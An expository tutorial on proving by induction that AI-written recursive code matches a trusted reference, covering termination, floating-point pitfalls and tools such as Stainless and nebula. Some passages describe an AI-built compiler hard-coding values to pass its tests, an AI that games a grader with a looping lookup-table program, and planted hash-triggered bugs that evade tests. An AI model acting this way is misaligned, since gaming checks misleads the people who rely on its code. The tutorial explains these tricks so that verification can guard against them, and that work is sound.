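# Proving by induction that AI-written recursive code matches a reference implementation

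## What it means for a program to match a reference

Two programs are equivalent when they return the same result on every input. A teacher may need to check this when comparing a student's solution with a model answer, as may a company that has rewritten an old system in a new language. AI systems now do a good deal of this rewriting. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof system Lean, mentions that Amazon's cloud division used AI to modernise 40 million lines of COBOL for Toyota.

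The *reference* is the trusted program, and its behaviour defines what counts as correct. The *candidate* is the program being checked, here usually one that an AI system wrote. A proof that the two match has to cover every input, however large. For recursive programs, such proofs use mathematical induction.

A function is recursive when its definition calls the function itself, normally on a smaller input. Lists are the standard case. A list is either empty or consists of a first element, its head, and a shorter list, its tail. Here are two ways to add up a list of integers:

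```
sumR(l):
    if l is empty:  return 0
    otherwise:      return head(l) + sumR(tail(l))

sumA(l, a):
    if l is empty:  return a
    otherwise:      return sumA(tail(l), a + head(l))
```

The reference, `sumR`, computes 3 + (5 + (2 + 0)) = 10 on the list [3, 5, 2]. The candidate, `sumA`, keeps a running total in its second argument, the accumulator. On the same list, the total goes from 0 to 3, then 8, then 10, which `sumA` returns. We want to prove that sumA(l, 0) = sumR(l) for every list l.

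The second version can use less memory. `sumR` cannot finish its first addition until it has summed the whole tail, so the computer has to keep every pending addition in a region of memory called the stack. In a web browser, the stack runs out at a list of 10,000 elements, according to lecture slides from the University of Washington. `sumA` has nothing left to do after its recursive call, so a compiler can turn that call into a plain jump that uses no extra stack. Lean's textbook, *Functional Programming in Lean*, works through the same pair of programs and notes that the original is often much easier to understand, while the rewritten one is safer to run. The claim that the two match is only about the values they determine, so it does not rule out `sumR` crashing the browser on a long enough list.

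### Partial and total equivalence

A program may run forever on some input and return nothing, so "the same result on every input" needs a more precise definition. Fuhs, Kop and Nishida (2014), in *Verifying Procedural Programs via Constrained Rewriting Induction*, give the two usual ones. Two programs are *partially equivalent* if they return the same value on every input on which both terminate. They are *totally equivalent* if, in addition, both terminate on all inputs. A candidate that loops forever on every input is partially equivalent to any reference, so termination must be proved separately.

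*Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) uses "partial equivalence" in a stricter sense, requiring the new program to terminate with the same output on every input where the old one terminates. Because usage varies, readers who see "equivalent" in a tool's output should check which notion the tool proves.

"Every input" also needs a limit, since few functions make sense on everything their types permit. Fuhs and colleagues discuss a C function that takes an array and its length and returns the sum of the elements. If the caller passes a length greater than the array's real size, the function reads memory outside the array, and comparing results is pointless. So the claim needs a condition, in this case that the length is between 0 and the array's size. The two programs have to agree only on inputs that meet the condition, which are called the allowed inputs.

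### Why a program can stand in for a specification

The classical way to verify a program is to specify in logic what it should do and prove that it does so. A specification for summing a list would have to define a sum, and the natural definition is the same as `sumR`, with zero for the empty list and otherwise the head plus the sum of the tail.

The same shortcut works for larger programs. Fuhs and colleagues point out that their users don't need a separate specification language, because a reference implementation in the candidate's own language is enough, and it doesn't have to be fast. For AI-written code in particular, De Moura recommends that the user and the AI together write a simple model that is slow but obviously correct, and that the AI then write an efficient version and prove the two equivalent. In teaching, the reference already exists, and Milovančević and Kunčak (2023),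 in *Proving and Disproving Equivalence of Functional Programming Assignments*, ask the instructor only for a correct solution. People can also run a reference, and most of them find it easier to judge a program by its output than to judge a page of logic by reading it.

Matching a reference means reproducing everything it does, including things nobody cares about or wants. Charalambous and colleagues give the example of a function that should trim a box's width and height by a fixed margin. The old version trims only the width, and the new version trims both. A check for full equivalence correctly reports the repair as a difference, but that result is not much help. They therefore define a weaker relation, conditional equivalence, which requires agreement only where the old program already behaved properly. A worse problem is that the candidate may reproduce an error in the reference, in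 which case the check finds no difference. For this reason, Sayedoff and Strichman (2022) acknowledge in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* that agreement with an older version is a weaker notion of correctness than agreement with a specification.

### Why tests cannot settle the claim

Suppose a tester compares sumA(l, 0) with sumR(l) on a million lists and finds no difference. sumA could still add correctly up to the length of the longest list tested and wrongly beyond it. *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs* (Allamanis and Yin, 2025) describes the extreme case, a program that passes every test without solving the problem, by looking up each test input in a table of expected outputs. Something similar happens in practice. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, a C compiler that Anthropic built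 with AI agents hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite.

Most mistakes show up on short lists, where tests catch them easily, which is why Lean's textbook recommends testing both versions before trying to prove anything. But some innocent mistakes show up only on enormous inputs. Milovančević and Kunčak found one in a public collection of student programs. The assignment was to add natural numbers in unary notation, where a number is a chain of "successor" marks ending in zero, so 3 is the successor of the successor of the successor of zero. Several students converted both chains to machine integers, added those, and converted the result back, which works on any input a tester would think of.

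In the paper's version of the program, however, a machine integer is a signed 32-bit number with a maximum of 2³¹ − 1, a little over two billion. Once a chain reaches length 2³¹, the conversion overflows, and the final answer can be too small. The program passed all the supplied test cases, and TestML, a tool for finding logical errors in student programs, found no counterexample and classified it as correct. Exposing the fault by running the program would require a chain of about two billion marks, and tools that trace execution paths symbolically would have to follow a path of that length.

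That fault hardly matters on unary numbers, where Milovančević and Kunčak admit that the inputs are unrealistically large. But the same mistake appears in a second program, which adds numbers stored as lists of binary digits. Their tool found a counterexample there with a list of 35 elements, short enough to fit on one line of a page. TestML had missed that mistake too.

Deliberate faults are even harder to catch with tests. De Moura notes that an adversary can study a test suite and plant bugs designed to evade it. For example, one added line could make `sumA` return 0 whenever the head of the list equals a particular 128-bit number K. A test that draws the head at random from the 2¹²⁸ possible values hits K with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸, and a million such tests hit it at least once with probability of about 3 in 10³³. Running a billion times as many tests would raise that to about 3 in 10²⁴.

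The calculation assumes that the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Someone who reads the source will notice the comparison with K. A careful saboteur can compare a cryptographic hash of the head instead. A reader can then see that the code is suspicious, but not which input triggers it.

Reading the source does help with ordinary faults, and Allamanis and Yin at Google DeepMind measured how much. Their system, ProbeGen, shows a language model the code of two programs and asks for an input on which they differ. It runs both programs on that input and reports the outputs to the model, which tries again. The main experiment allowed at most 21 model calls per candidate. The candidates were about 10,000 AI-written Python solutions to problems in LBPP, a benchmark with tests and a reference solution for each problem. Among the solutions that both methods could run, 44.4% passed the benchmark's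 tests, and ProbeGen found a counterexample for 24.3% of those that passed.

Some of these counterexamples were unfair because they used inputs that were not allowed, such as a negative number of students, or depended on differences the task left open, such as whether a list of positions should come back as [3, 4] or [4, 3]. A second model call filtered out such cases before the count, but when the authors checked a sample of the remaining counterexamples by hand, only 77.1% were valid. Correcting for this lowers the figure to 18.7% (given as 18% in the abstract), so nearly one in five of the solutions that the tests had treated as equivalent to the reference were not.

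That number measures how good the benchmark's tests are, not how often AI-written code is wrong. To get varied mistakes, Allamanis and Yin told the models to write as, for example, a "careless" data analyst or a "rushed" teacher. The models are also from early 2025 or before. The benchmark's tests are probably better than those most code gets. ProbeGen misses some mistakes too, since 5.9% of the solutions failed the benchmark's tests although ProbeGen had found nothing wrong with them. As Allamanis and Yin say, a single counterexample disproves equivalence, but failing to find one doesn't prove it, however many searches are run.

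### Induction and the programs that check it

Mathematical induction can prove a fact about infinitely many inputs in finitely many steps. For example, let double(l) return the empty list when l is empty, and otherwise put twice the head of l in front of double(tail). We can prove that double(l) has the same length as l. In the base case, l is empty and both lengths are 0. In the induction step, l is not empty, and we assume that double(tail) is as long as the tail. This assumption is the *induction hypothesis*. Since double(l) is one element longer than double(tail), and l is one element longer than its tail, double(l) and l have the same length. Every list can be built from the empty list by adding elements one at a time, so the two cases prove the fact for all lists. Proving the claim about `sumA` takes more work because the function's second argument changes between recursive calls.

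People can do such proofs on paper, but the proofs are long, dull and easy to get wrong, so machines do most of the checking. An *SMT solver* is a program that automatically decides many logical formulas about numbers, data types and functions. It tries to show that a formula always holds or to find values that make it false. When neither function is recursive, Milovančević and Kunčak's system gives the solver the whole equivalence as a formula. When either function is recursive, the system sets up the induction itself and leaves the individual steps to the solver.

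A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is a system that checks proofs written by a person or an AI. Proof assistants are large and complicated, and an error anywhere in them might let a false proof through, so their designers confine the final check to a small component called the *kernel*. In Rocq, a user types commands called tactics, which gradually build a complete formal proof. The kernel then checks that proof without relying on the tactics. De Moura says a suitable kernel can be a few thousand lines of code, which is short enough for people to audit completely. People who trust the kernel and have read the statement it accepted therefore don't need to trust the AI that wrote the proof. These two conditions are separate, and Lean's reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means.

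### Proof, counterexample, timeout

An attempt to show that a candidate matches its reference can end in three ways. The tool may find a proof, in which case the two programs match on all allowed inputs. It may find a *counterexample*, an input on which the programs return different results, which anyone can confirm by running them. Or it may find neither before it stops, which is a *timeout*. Milovančević and Kunčak built their system on the verification tool Stainless, whose documentation, *Equivalence Checking*, labels these candidates Correct, Incorrect and Unknown, respectively. No tool can eliminate the third outcome entirely, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent.

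All three occur in one exercise from their paper, a function that checks whether a list of integers is in non-decreasing order. The reference compares each element with the next. `isSortedA` compares the first pair correctly but uses "less than" instead of "at most" for later pairs, so it accepts [0, 0] but rejects [0, 0, 0], which the tool reports as a counterexample. The tool proves that `isSortedB` matches the reference. `isSortedC` is also correct, but the tool times out when comparing it directly with the reference, and certifies it by proving it equal to `isSortedB`.

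## Translating both programs and proving that they terminate

Provers work on functions and equations in their own logic, not directly on C or Scala, so the first step is to translate the reference and the candidate into that logic. The theorem is then about the two translations. If they leave out something that affects the real programs, the proof can be correct even though the candidate returns different results from the reference.

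### Numbers

In the running example, `sumR` and `sumA` add the same elements in a different order, which makes no difference for mathematical integers but can change a floating-point result. For the list [0.1, 0.2, 0.3] in 64-bit floating point, `sumR` computes 0.1 + (0.2 + (0.3 + 0)) and returns 0.6, while `sumA` computes ((0 + 0.1) + 0.2) + 0.3 and returns 0.6000000000000001. The results differ because the computer rounds after every addition. It rounds 0.1 + 0.2 to 0.30000000000000004 and 0.2 + 0.3 to 0.5.

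The two programs are equal over the real numbers, so a prover that translates floating-point numbers as reals will certify them as equal. *Verifying Floating-Point Programs in Stainless* (Gilot, Bergström and Darulova, 2026) reports that VeriFast, a verifier that handles Java, translates them this way. The paper's extension of Stainless, a verifier for Scala programs, models the numbers bit by bit, and in that model the claim about `sumA` is false.

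A user who needs floating point has to change the program or the claim. Running `sumA` on the reversed list would work, because it then performs the same additions as `sumR` with the operands swapped, which does not change a floating-point sum. Proving instead that the results differ by at most some small amount is harder. Gilot and colleagues note that the analyses used to bound rounding errors are designed for small arithmetic kernels and do not support recursion.

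Floating point also complicates what "the same result" means. Invalid operations such as the square root of −1 return a special value, NaN ("not a number"), and Scala's equality test returns false when it compares NaN with itself. By that test, `sumR` does not match itself on a list that contains NaN. The test also treats 0.0 and −0.0 as equal, although a later check for a positive sign can distinguish them. Stainless normally assumes that every value equals itself, which would let it prove that NaN equals NaN, so by default it no longer applies theorems about arbitrary types to floating-point numbers. Results that are functions also cause problems, because Stainless compares them by identity. Milovančević and Kunčak had to leave out an assignment on composing functions for this reason.

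With machine integers, whether `sumR` and `sumA` match depends on how overflow is handled. In Scala, a 32-bit sum that gets too large wraps around to the negative numbers. This is addition modulo 2³², where order doesn't matter, so the two functions match. They don't match if an overflow stops the program with an error. On the list [2³¹ − 1, 1, −1], `sumR` adds 1 and −1 first and returns 2³¹ − 1, while `sumA` overflows at its second addition. If we translate both functions to unbounded integers, we can prove that they match, but this result is wrong for programs that stop on overflow.

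Such overflows occur in ordinary code. Gilot and colleagues checked a function from the chess site Lichess that computes the percentage of a player's moves that were correct. The function multiplies by 100 before it divides. With 1,073,741,832 moves and 730,144,766 errors, the product overflows and the percentage is slightly below zero. Nobody plays that many moves, but the inputs met every condition in the specification.

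### Loops, errors and library functions

The functions in a prover's logic take arguments and return values, and they have no variables that change over time. A translation therefore turns a loop into a recursive function that takes the loop's variables as arguments. Fuhs and colleagues translate a C loop that sums the first n elements of an array into rules that amount to this:

```
sumLoop(arr, n):  return go(arr, n, 0, 0)

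go(arr, n, total, i):
    if i >= n:                     return (arr, total)
    if i < 0 or i >= size(arr):    return error
    otherwise:                     return go(arr, n, total + arr[i], i + 1)
```

The recursive call is the last thing `go` does, as in `sumA`, and `total` is an accumulator. So comparing a loop with a plainly recursive reference leads to the same kind of proof as comparing `sumA` with `sumR`.

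`go` returns the array along with the total, so the prover can detect changes to the array. Another C program in the paper computes the right sum by overwriting the array with running totals, although the assignment forbids changing it. A further program never sets its total to 0 at the start. In its translation, the total starts as an arbitrary integer, whereas in the compiled program it may happen to start at 0, letting the tests pass.

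The translation also turns global variables into arguments. Elenbogen (2014), in *Proving Mutual Termination of Programs*, points out that no tool can always determine which variables a function reads when the program accesses memory through pointers. A tool can pass more variables than the function reads, which may make a proof fail but cannot make a false claim provable.

In the rules above, reading outside the array produces a separate result, `error`. Milovančević and Kunčak work in a language without exceptions, so they replaced exceptions with sentinel values, which are ordinary values that stand for a failure. This is safe only if no successful run returns the sentinel. For example, suppose −1 stands for a crash in a program that finds the largest element of a list. A candidate that crashes on [−1] would then match a reference that correctly returns −1.

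The translation states the allowed inputs as a precondition, such as 0 ≤ n ≤ size(arr). Someone has to decide which inputs to exclude, often with little evidence. In the floating-point study, two of the authors independently wrote specifications for functions from public code, relying on clues like a variable named `count`, which presumably is never negative. They could not agree on the specifications for 9 of 52 source files and kept both versions.

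The tool can unfold library functions with short definitions, such as those that run over a list, like any other code. SMT solvers don't support the sine function, and its implementation is too complicated to unfold, so Gilot and colleagues give the solver only a contract, a list of proved facts such as that the result lies between −1 and 1. This is enough if both programs take the sine of the same number, because the solver treats sine as a function that returns equal results for equal arguments. If the candidate gets its result some other way, the solver may use a false "sine" that satisfies the contract but makes the programs differ. In their evaluation, which checked specifications rather than equivalence, 8 of 19 benchmarks that used such functions produced false counterexamples for this reason. Running both programs on a counterexample that involves library functions shows whether they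 really differ.

Operations with the same name can give different results in the program's language and the solver's. In Scala, the remainder 14.5 % 1.5 is 1.0, but the corresponding operation in the solvers' standard language gives −0.5, so Stainless rejects all floating-point remainders. The translation may also depend on tests. For most of the mathematical library, Gilot and colleagues rewrote the original code by hand into a form that suits the solver, then compared the two versions on ten million random inputs.

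Most translations omit memory, though they could include it, so a proof about `sumR` doesn't cover the stack overflow on long lists. *Operationally-based Program Equivalence Proofs using LCTRSs* (Ciobâcă, Lucanu and Buruiană, 2020) includes the stack's size in its model and proves that a recursive function with an unlimited stack matches its tail-recursive version running with a limited one.

### Termination measures

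A recursive function terminates if some quantity, called a *termination measure*, gets smaller at every recursive call and cannot keep shrinking forever. In the simplest case, the measure is a natural number computed from the arguments. For `sumR` and `sumA`, it is the length of the list. For `go`, it is n − i, which shrinks as the index i grows, and the function stops when n − i reaches zero.

The choice of integers also affects termination. Milovančević, Fuhs and Kunčak (2025), in *Proving Termination of Scala Programs by Constrained Term Rewriting*, give the example of a function that calls itself with i + 1 as long as i ≤ n. The function always terminates with unbounded integers, but with 32-bit integers and n = 2³¹ − 1 it runs forever, because every possible i is at most n and i wraps around after reaching n.

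Termination can also depend on preconditions. In another of their examples, a helper function loops forever on some arguments that its only caller never passes. The program always terminates when started from the caller, but their method rejects it because every function must terminate on all arguments.

Finding a measure can take some thought even for a short program. This one, simplified from a student assignment in the study by Milovančević and Kunčak, evaluates logical formulas built from the constants True and False with Not and Imply:

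```
eval(f):
    if f is True:          return true
    if f is False:         return false
    if f is Not(g):        return not eval(g)
    if f is Imply(g, h):   return eval(Not(g)) or eval(h)
```

The last line makes a recursive call on Not(g), which is a new formula rather than a part of Imply(g, h), so a checker that accepts only calls on parts of the input will reject the program. Counting the Nots and Implies in the formula doesn't help either, because the count doesn't always fall. Imply(False, True) contains one, and so does Not(False), the formula in the recursive call. The depth of the formula fails on the same example.

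Termination can be proved with a weighted size that counts each Imply as 2 and each Not as 1. Imply(g, h) then has size 2 + size(g) + size(h), while Not(g) has size 1 + size(g), which is smaller by at least 1. The calls on g and h also reduce the size by at least 1. Counting each constant as 1 would work too, since size(h) would then always be positive. Stainless did not find a measure by itself, and Milovančević and Kunčak supplied a weighted size by hand.

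For some functions, no simple numeric measure shrinks with every recursive call. The Ackermann function is A(0, n) = n + 1, A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1), and otherwise A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1)). Each recursive call either reduces m, though the second argument may become enormous, or keeps m the same and reduces n. The measure is the pair (m, n) in dictionary order, where m is compared first and n only if the values of m are equal. Every sequence of shrinking pairs ends, although it can be very long.

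McCarthy's 91 function is harder for a different reason. M(n) is n − 10 if n is greater than 100, and M(M(n + 11)) otherwise. The value 101 − n shrinks at the inner call. At the outer call the argument is M(n + 11), so we need to know that M(n + 11) is greater than n. We have to prove this fact about the function's return value together with termination. The programming language PML₂ lets us prove termination through equivalence instead. *PML 2* (2019) describes a proof that the function equals a simple one without recursion. Equivalence in PML₂ preserves termination, so the original function must terminate too.

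### Why a looping program can be "proved" equal to anything

An inductive proof that the two programs return the same results depends on their termination, so termination has to be proved first.

The program f(x) = f(x) calls itself on the same input forever. If we apply functional induction, which follows the recursive calls of f, we can prove f(x) = g(x) for any function g. The induction hypothesis is that f and g agree on the argument of the recursive call. That argument is x, so the hypothesis is already the claim f(x) = g(x). Unfolding the definition of f gives f(x), and the hypothesis turns this into g(x), which completes the proof.

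The argument used no property of g, so we could apply it once with g always 0 and once with g always 1, and conclude that 0 = 1, after which the logic proves every statement. The same kind of step is harmless for `sumR` because the hypothesis concerns the tail, which is shorter, and the chain of tails ends at the empty list. This is why proof assistants require a recursive definition to terminate before they accept it as an ordinary function. *Termination Checking in Agda Core*, a thesis on the proof assistant Agda, likewise explains that unrestricted recursion may make the logic inconsistent.

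Existing equivalence checkers can mislead users when a program doesn't terminate. Milovančević, Fuhs and colleagues (2024), in *Proving Termination via Measure Transfer in Equivalence Checking*, gave the equivalence checker REVE two C functions. Both return 1 when x is 1. On any other x, one returns 2 and the other calls itself with the same x. REVE reported that "the programs have been proved equivalent". Its developers state that its proofs assume termination, so the verdict is correct under that assumption, but a user who reads only the verdict will be misled.

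A one-letter mistake can stop a program from terminating. If the line for Not(g) in `eval` calls eval(f) instead of eval(g), the program loops whenever it has to evaluate a Not. Milovančević and colleagues use the correct and incorrect versions as the warm-up example in their 2025 slides, and warn that tools without termination checks can report the two as equivalent.

A slip like that usually shows up in the first few tests. The greater worry is an author who is trying to get past the checker. Milovančević and Kunčak were concerned about students who might submit a looping program to trick an automatic grader. An AI system that is rewarded when the tests pass and the prover accepts could do the same. It could write a candidate that looks up the answers to the test inputs in a table and calls itself with the same arguments on all other inputs. That candidate passes the tests and is partially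 equivalent to the reference, so a checker that leaves termination to the user will correctly prove partial equivalence.

The reference implementation needs a termination check too, even when it is trusted. In the Stainless study, the supplied model solution for an assignment on counting the ways to make change did not terminate on some invalid inputs, and Milovančević and Kunčak had to repair it.

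### Where termination proofs failed

Milovančević and Kunčak's study began with 15 assignments but dropped two because of problems proving termination. One asks for addition in an unusual number system and the other for the derivative of an algebraic expression. Stainless could not find termination measures even for the reference solutions, and for the number system it proved termination for only 5% of the programs. The two assignments account for 649 of about 4,660 submissions. For several other assignments, Milovančević and Kunčak added some measures by hand. Their 86% success rate applies only to programs whose termination they had already established, sometimes with these manual measures.

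They also tried 17 pairs of programs from earlier work on equivalence. The pairs based on Ackermann and McCarthy 91 failed because Stainless could not prove termination automatically. REVE and another tool, RVT, certified both pairs, but neither had to prove termination, since REVE assumes it and RVT aims at partial equivalence.

None of these failures shows that a program loops forever. Milovančević and colleagues observe that tools like Stainless are good at checking a measure but much worse at inventing one. This suits untrusted code quite well, because a person or an AI system can propose the measure, and a bad proposal does no harm since the tool checks it. Specialised termination provers can also help. The rewriting method from the 2025 slides translates a Scala program into rules for such a prover, which then proves, without a hand-written measure, that `eval` terminates. *Transition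 Invariants Revisited* (2026) describes a format in which one tool exports its termination argument so that another can validate it.

### Taking the measure from the reference

Two programs that compute the same thing often terminate for the same reason, so the reference is an obvious place to look for a measure for the candidate. Milovančević and colleagues built this guess into Stainless, and *Automated Induction for Proving Program Equivalence* (Milovancevic, 2025) presents it as a new use of equivalence checking.

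The user annotates the reference with a measure, and Stainless proves that the reference terminates. Stainless then tries to prove the candidate equal to the reference, assuming that the candidate terminates. If this succeeds, Stainless checks whether the reference's measure also shrinks at every recursive call of the candidate. If it does, the candidate terminates and the equivalence proof is complete. The program f(x) = f(x) would pass the conditional proof, as before, but it fails the last check because it calls itself with the same argument, so no measure can shrink.

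The guess often works. In an assignment on summing f(i) between two limits, 704 submissions had needed hand-written measures, and the transfer completed the proof for 678 of them. Of the other 26 submissions, 15 contained an inner function with no counterpart in the reference, and the equivalence proof itself failed for 11. For the formula evaluator, Stainless could not find a measure for 37 submissions. A person had found one for 25 of the 37, and the transfer succeeded for 27 of the 37.

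It succeeded less often on two other assignments, with 22 of 41 submissions on greatest common divisors and 5 of 22 on prime numbers. A measure has to stay at or above zero, and the borrowed one became negative on a prime-number program that was correct and did terminate, so this kind of failure is not evidence against the candidate.

### Proving that both programs stop on the same inputs

Some programs should not terminate on every input, and for others nobody can find a measure that proves termination. It is still possible to prove that such programs are partially equivalent, meaning that they return the same result whenever both terminate. Induction along the chain of recursive calls is valid here because the chain is finite in any run that terminates. A function defined by f(x) = f(x) is partially equivalent to every program, but this result is useless because f never returns anything.

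We must still prove that the candidate terminates on every input where the reference does. Elenbogen calls two programs *mutually terminating* if they terminate on exactly the same inputs, and gives a rule for proving it. Two functions are mutually terminating if, for every input, running one level of each function produces the same recursive calls with the same arguments. This works because an infinite run requires an infinite chain of calls, and any such chain in one program also exists in the other.

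The rule does not require a proof that the chain ends. Elenbogen illustrates this with the Collatz process, which repeatedly halves an even number or replaces an odd number a by 3a + 1. When he wrote, it had been an open question for decades whether the process reaches 1 from every starting point. His two programs both follow the process, but for odd a one computes 3a + 1 and the other computes 6 × (a / 2) + 4, where the division rounds down. The two expressions are equal for every odd a (for a = 7, both give 22), so the programs make the same calls and terminate on the same inputs, whether or not the process always reaches 1.

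Those two programs return different results because one counts even numbers and the other counts odd numbers. A proof of equivalence therefore needs partial equivalence as well as mutual termination. Together, these ensure that on each input, either both programs run forever or both return the same result. If the reference always terminates, the programs are totally equivalent. The candidate may then also make fewer calls than the reference, because leaving out calls cannot create an endless chain of calls.

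The rule works best on programs with similar structure, such as successive versions of one program. `sumA` has an accumulator argument that `sumR` lacks, but Elenbogen's method can ignore arguments that don't affect termination, including this one. The rule does not apply if the candidate halves its list while the reference goes through it element by element, because the two programs make different calls.

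### Coinduction for lazy languages

In a lazy language such as Haskell, a program evaluates an expression only when it needs the value, and only as far as necessary. Programmers use this to define infinite lists and read as many elements as they want. Requiring termination would exclude good programs like these, and induction on an infinite list has no base case.

*Coinduction* is the method for such cases. Let `ones` be the list that starts with 1 and continues with `ones`, and let `pairs` be the list that starts with 1, 1 and continues with `pairs`. To prove them equal, compare their first elements, which are both 1. Removing these leaves `ones` on one side and a 1 followed by `pairs` on the other. Both again begin with 1, and removing it leaves `ones` and `pairs`, the two lists we started with. The same steps now repeat forever without finding a difference, so the lists are equal.

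*Checking equivalence in a non-strict language* (Kolesar, Piskac and Hallahan, 2025) presents nebula, a tool that does this automatically for Haskell. Nebula evaluates both programs on unknown inputs, splits into cases where necessary, and looks for a pair of expressions with the same form as an earlier pair. Both programs must have taken at least one step between the two pairs, which prevents circular proofs that establish nothing. This rule handles the definition f(x) = f(x) directly. When nebula compares f with the constant 0, f can keep taking steps but 0 can't take any, so nebula can't complete a circular proof that the two are equivalent. It can instead detect that f has returned to its starting point and report non-termination as the difference.

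Unlike total equivalence, the equivalence that nebula proves also covers infinite inputs, inputs that contain errors, and programs that both run forever, so fewer pairs of programs satisfy it. For example, n − n = 0 holds for ordinary natural numbers, but in Haskell one can define a unary number n as its own successor. Subtracting n from itself then removes one successor from each side forever and never reaches 0. Kolesar and colleagues ran nebula on a standard set of equations written for finite inputs. Only 28% remained true under lazy evaluation, and nebula proved all of these and found counterexamples to the rest. A user who cares only about finite, error-free inputs can mark them as such, which makes many of the equations true again.

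## Choosing an induction and running the proof

After translating both programs, a user could give a general-purpose verifier a short program that runs both functions on the same unknown input and asserts that the results are equal. Veitsman (2016), in *Methods to Improve Completeness of Regression Verification*, tried this with two pairs of functions, one pair computing factorials and the other adding up the numbers from 1 to n. Three leading verifiers failed on both pairs.

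A general verifier has to infer how the two computations are related. Methods designed for equivalence start from the expectation that the programs stay in agreement, and most use this directly as an induction hypothesis. They differ mainly in which inputs they assume agreement on and in how similar the two programs must be.

### Structural induction

Structural induction follows the way the data is built, as in the first section's proof that double(l) has the same length as l. In *Proving Theorems About LISP Functions* (1975), Boyer and Moore credit Burstall with introducing the method into the literature in 1969, although McCarthy and Painter had used it two years earlier to prove a compiler correct. Boyer and Moore wrote a program that chooses and carries out such inductions without help.

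One example amounts to comparing two ways of joining three lists, append(a, append(b, c)) and append(append(a, b), c). The function append(x, y) returns y if x is empty, and otherwise puts the head of x in front of append(tail(x), y). The prover first has to choose which of the three lists to use for the induction.

The prover chooses which variable to induct on by trying to evaluate the claim with the symbols `a`, `b` and `c` in place of actual lists. Evaluation gets stuck wherever `append` has to look inside its first argument. This happens twice because of `a`, once because of `b` and once because of `append(a, b)`, so the prover picks `a`. The choice makes sense because the induction step replaces `a` with a list that has a visible head, which lets `append` take one more step.

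If `a` is empty, both sides evaluate to `append(b, c)`. Otherwise, let `x` be the head of `a` and `t` its tail. The left side evaluates to `x` followed by `append(t, append(b, c))`, and the right side to `x` followed by `append(append(t, b), c)`. The heads are the same, and the remaining lists are equal by the induction hypothesis. The prover needed only the definition of `append` for this proof. It also proved in 8 seconds that reversing a list twice gives back the original.

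Boyer and Moore's prover failed on functions with an accumulator. Their example is a function that reverses a list by moving its elements one at a time onto a second list. The recursive call has a longer second list, but the induction hypothesis covered only the original one, so it didn't apply. `sumA` causes the same problem. The remedy is to prove a more general claim, which the next section explains how to find.

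### Functional induction

Structural induction on a list gives a hypothesis about the tail, but many programs call themselves on something other than the tail. One student program in the study by Milovančević and Kunčak finds the largest element of a list by comparing the first two elements, dropping the smaller one, and calling itself on the remaining list. For [8, 3, 5], the recursive call is on [8, 5], while the tail is [3, 5]. Functional induction gives the hypothesis for [8, 5] because it follows the program's recursive calls. Its base cases are the branches without a recursive call.

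Milovančević and Kunčak automated this in Stainless by turning the induction into an ordinary verification task. Their system copies one of the two functions and gives the copy a postcondition that its result equals what the other function returns on the same input. Stainless then replaces the recursive call with the function's body and assumes the postcondition for that call. This assumption is the induction hypothesis, which is valid because Stainless has already proved that the function terminates. An SMT solver must then prove the postcondition for the original call.

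The sortedness exercise from the first section shows the whole process. These are the reference and the correct candidate `isSortedB`:

```
isSortedR(l):
    if l is empty:  return true
    otherwise:      return loop(head(l), tail(l))

loop(p, l):
    if l is empty:     return true
    if p <= head(l):   return loop(head(l), tail(l))
    otherwise:         return false

isSortedB(l):
    if l is empty:     return true
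    if tail(l) is not empty and head(l) > head(tail(l)):
                       return false
    otherwise:         return isSortedB(tail(l))
```

The system uses `isSortedB` as the template, so the postcondition is isSortedB(l) = isSortedR(l). There are four cases:

- **The list is empty.** Both functions return true.
- **The list starts with x and y, and x > y.** The candidate returns false. The reference calls `loop` with p = x on a list whose head is y, and `loop` returns false because x is greater than y.
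- **The list has one element, x.** The candidate calls itself on the empty list. By the hypothesis, the result is isSortedR of the empty list, which is true. The reference calls `loop` with p = x on the empty list, which also returns true.
- **The list starts with x and y, and x ≤ y.** Let r be the rest of the list after y. The candidate calls itself on the tail, and by the hypothesis the result is isSortedR(tail), which unfolds to loop(y, r). The reference calls `loop` with p = x on the tail. Since x ≤ y, this also becomes loop(y, r).

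In the last case, the solver does not have to determine whether loop(y, r) is true or false, because the same call appears on both sides.

The incorrect candidate, `isSortedA`, uses the wrong comparison for every pair after the first. On [0, 0, 0], the reference checks 0 ≤ 0 twice and returns true, while the candidate's second check is 0 < 0, so it returns false. Stainless unfolds calls one level at a time and looks for both a proof and a counterexample at each level, so it reaches lists of three elements quickly.

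Either function can serve as the template for the induction, and the choice can decide whether the proof succeeds, so the system tries both. When Milovančević and Kunčak switched functional induction off, the system found the same counterexamples but proved none of the 2,878 student programs it had certified with induction.

Isabelle and Rocq also provide functional induction as a ready-made proof step. In *Induction with Recursive Definitions in Superposition* (2021), Hajdu, Hozzová and colleagues extended Vampire, a saturation prover, with induction based on recursive calls. Such a prover assumes that the claim is false and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. The new version generates hypotheses that include the changed values of accumulators. This lets it prove that a function that flattens a tree into a list matches a version with an accumulator. The earlier Vampire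 and two competing provers had failed to prove this. The new version proved 3,223 of the 3,397 problems the team assembled, while the older one proved 1,641. Hajdu and colleagues report that it still has trouble when a proof needs a non-trivial lemma or when a function calls itself on something other than a part of its input.

### Replacing both recursive calls with one unknown function

Benny Godlin and Ofer Strichman devised a rule that treats the two programs symmetrically. It assumes that the programs' recursive calls return the same result when given the same arguments, and requires a proof that the programs' bodies then return the same result. The tool RVT implements this assumption by replacing the recursive calls in both programs with calls to a single *uninterpreted function*, U. The solver's only constraint on U is that equal arguments give equal results.

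Veitsman illustrates this with two versions of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor:

```
gcd1(a, b):
    if b = 0:   return a
    otherwise:  return gcd1(b, a mod b)

gcd2(a, b):
    if b > 0:   return gcd2(b, a mod b)
    otherwise:  return a
```

After the replacement, both functions return U(b, a mod b) if b is positive and a if b is zero. The results are equal whatever U is, so the rule proves the two versions equivalent for non-negative inputs. Because no recursion is left, a tool can always decide whether the two function bodies are equal. The restriction to non-negative inputs matters because, in C, gcd1(4, −2) returns −2 and gcd2(4, −2) returns 4.

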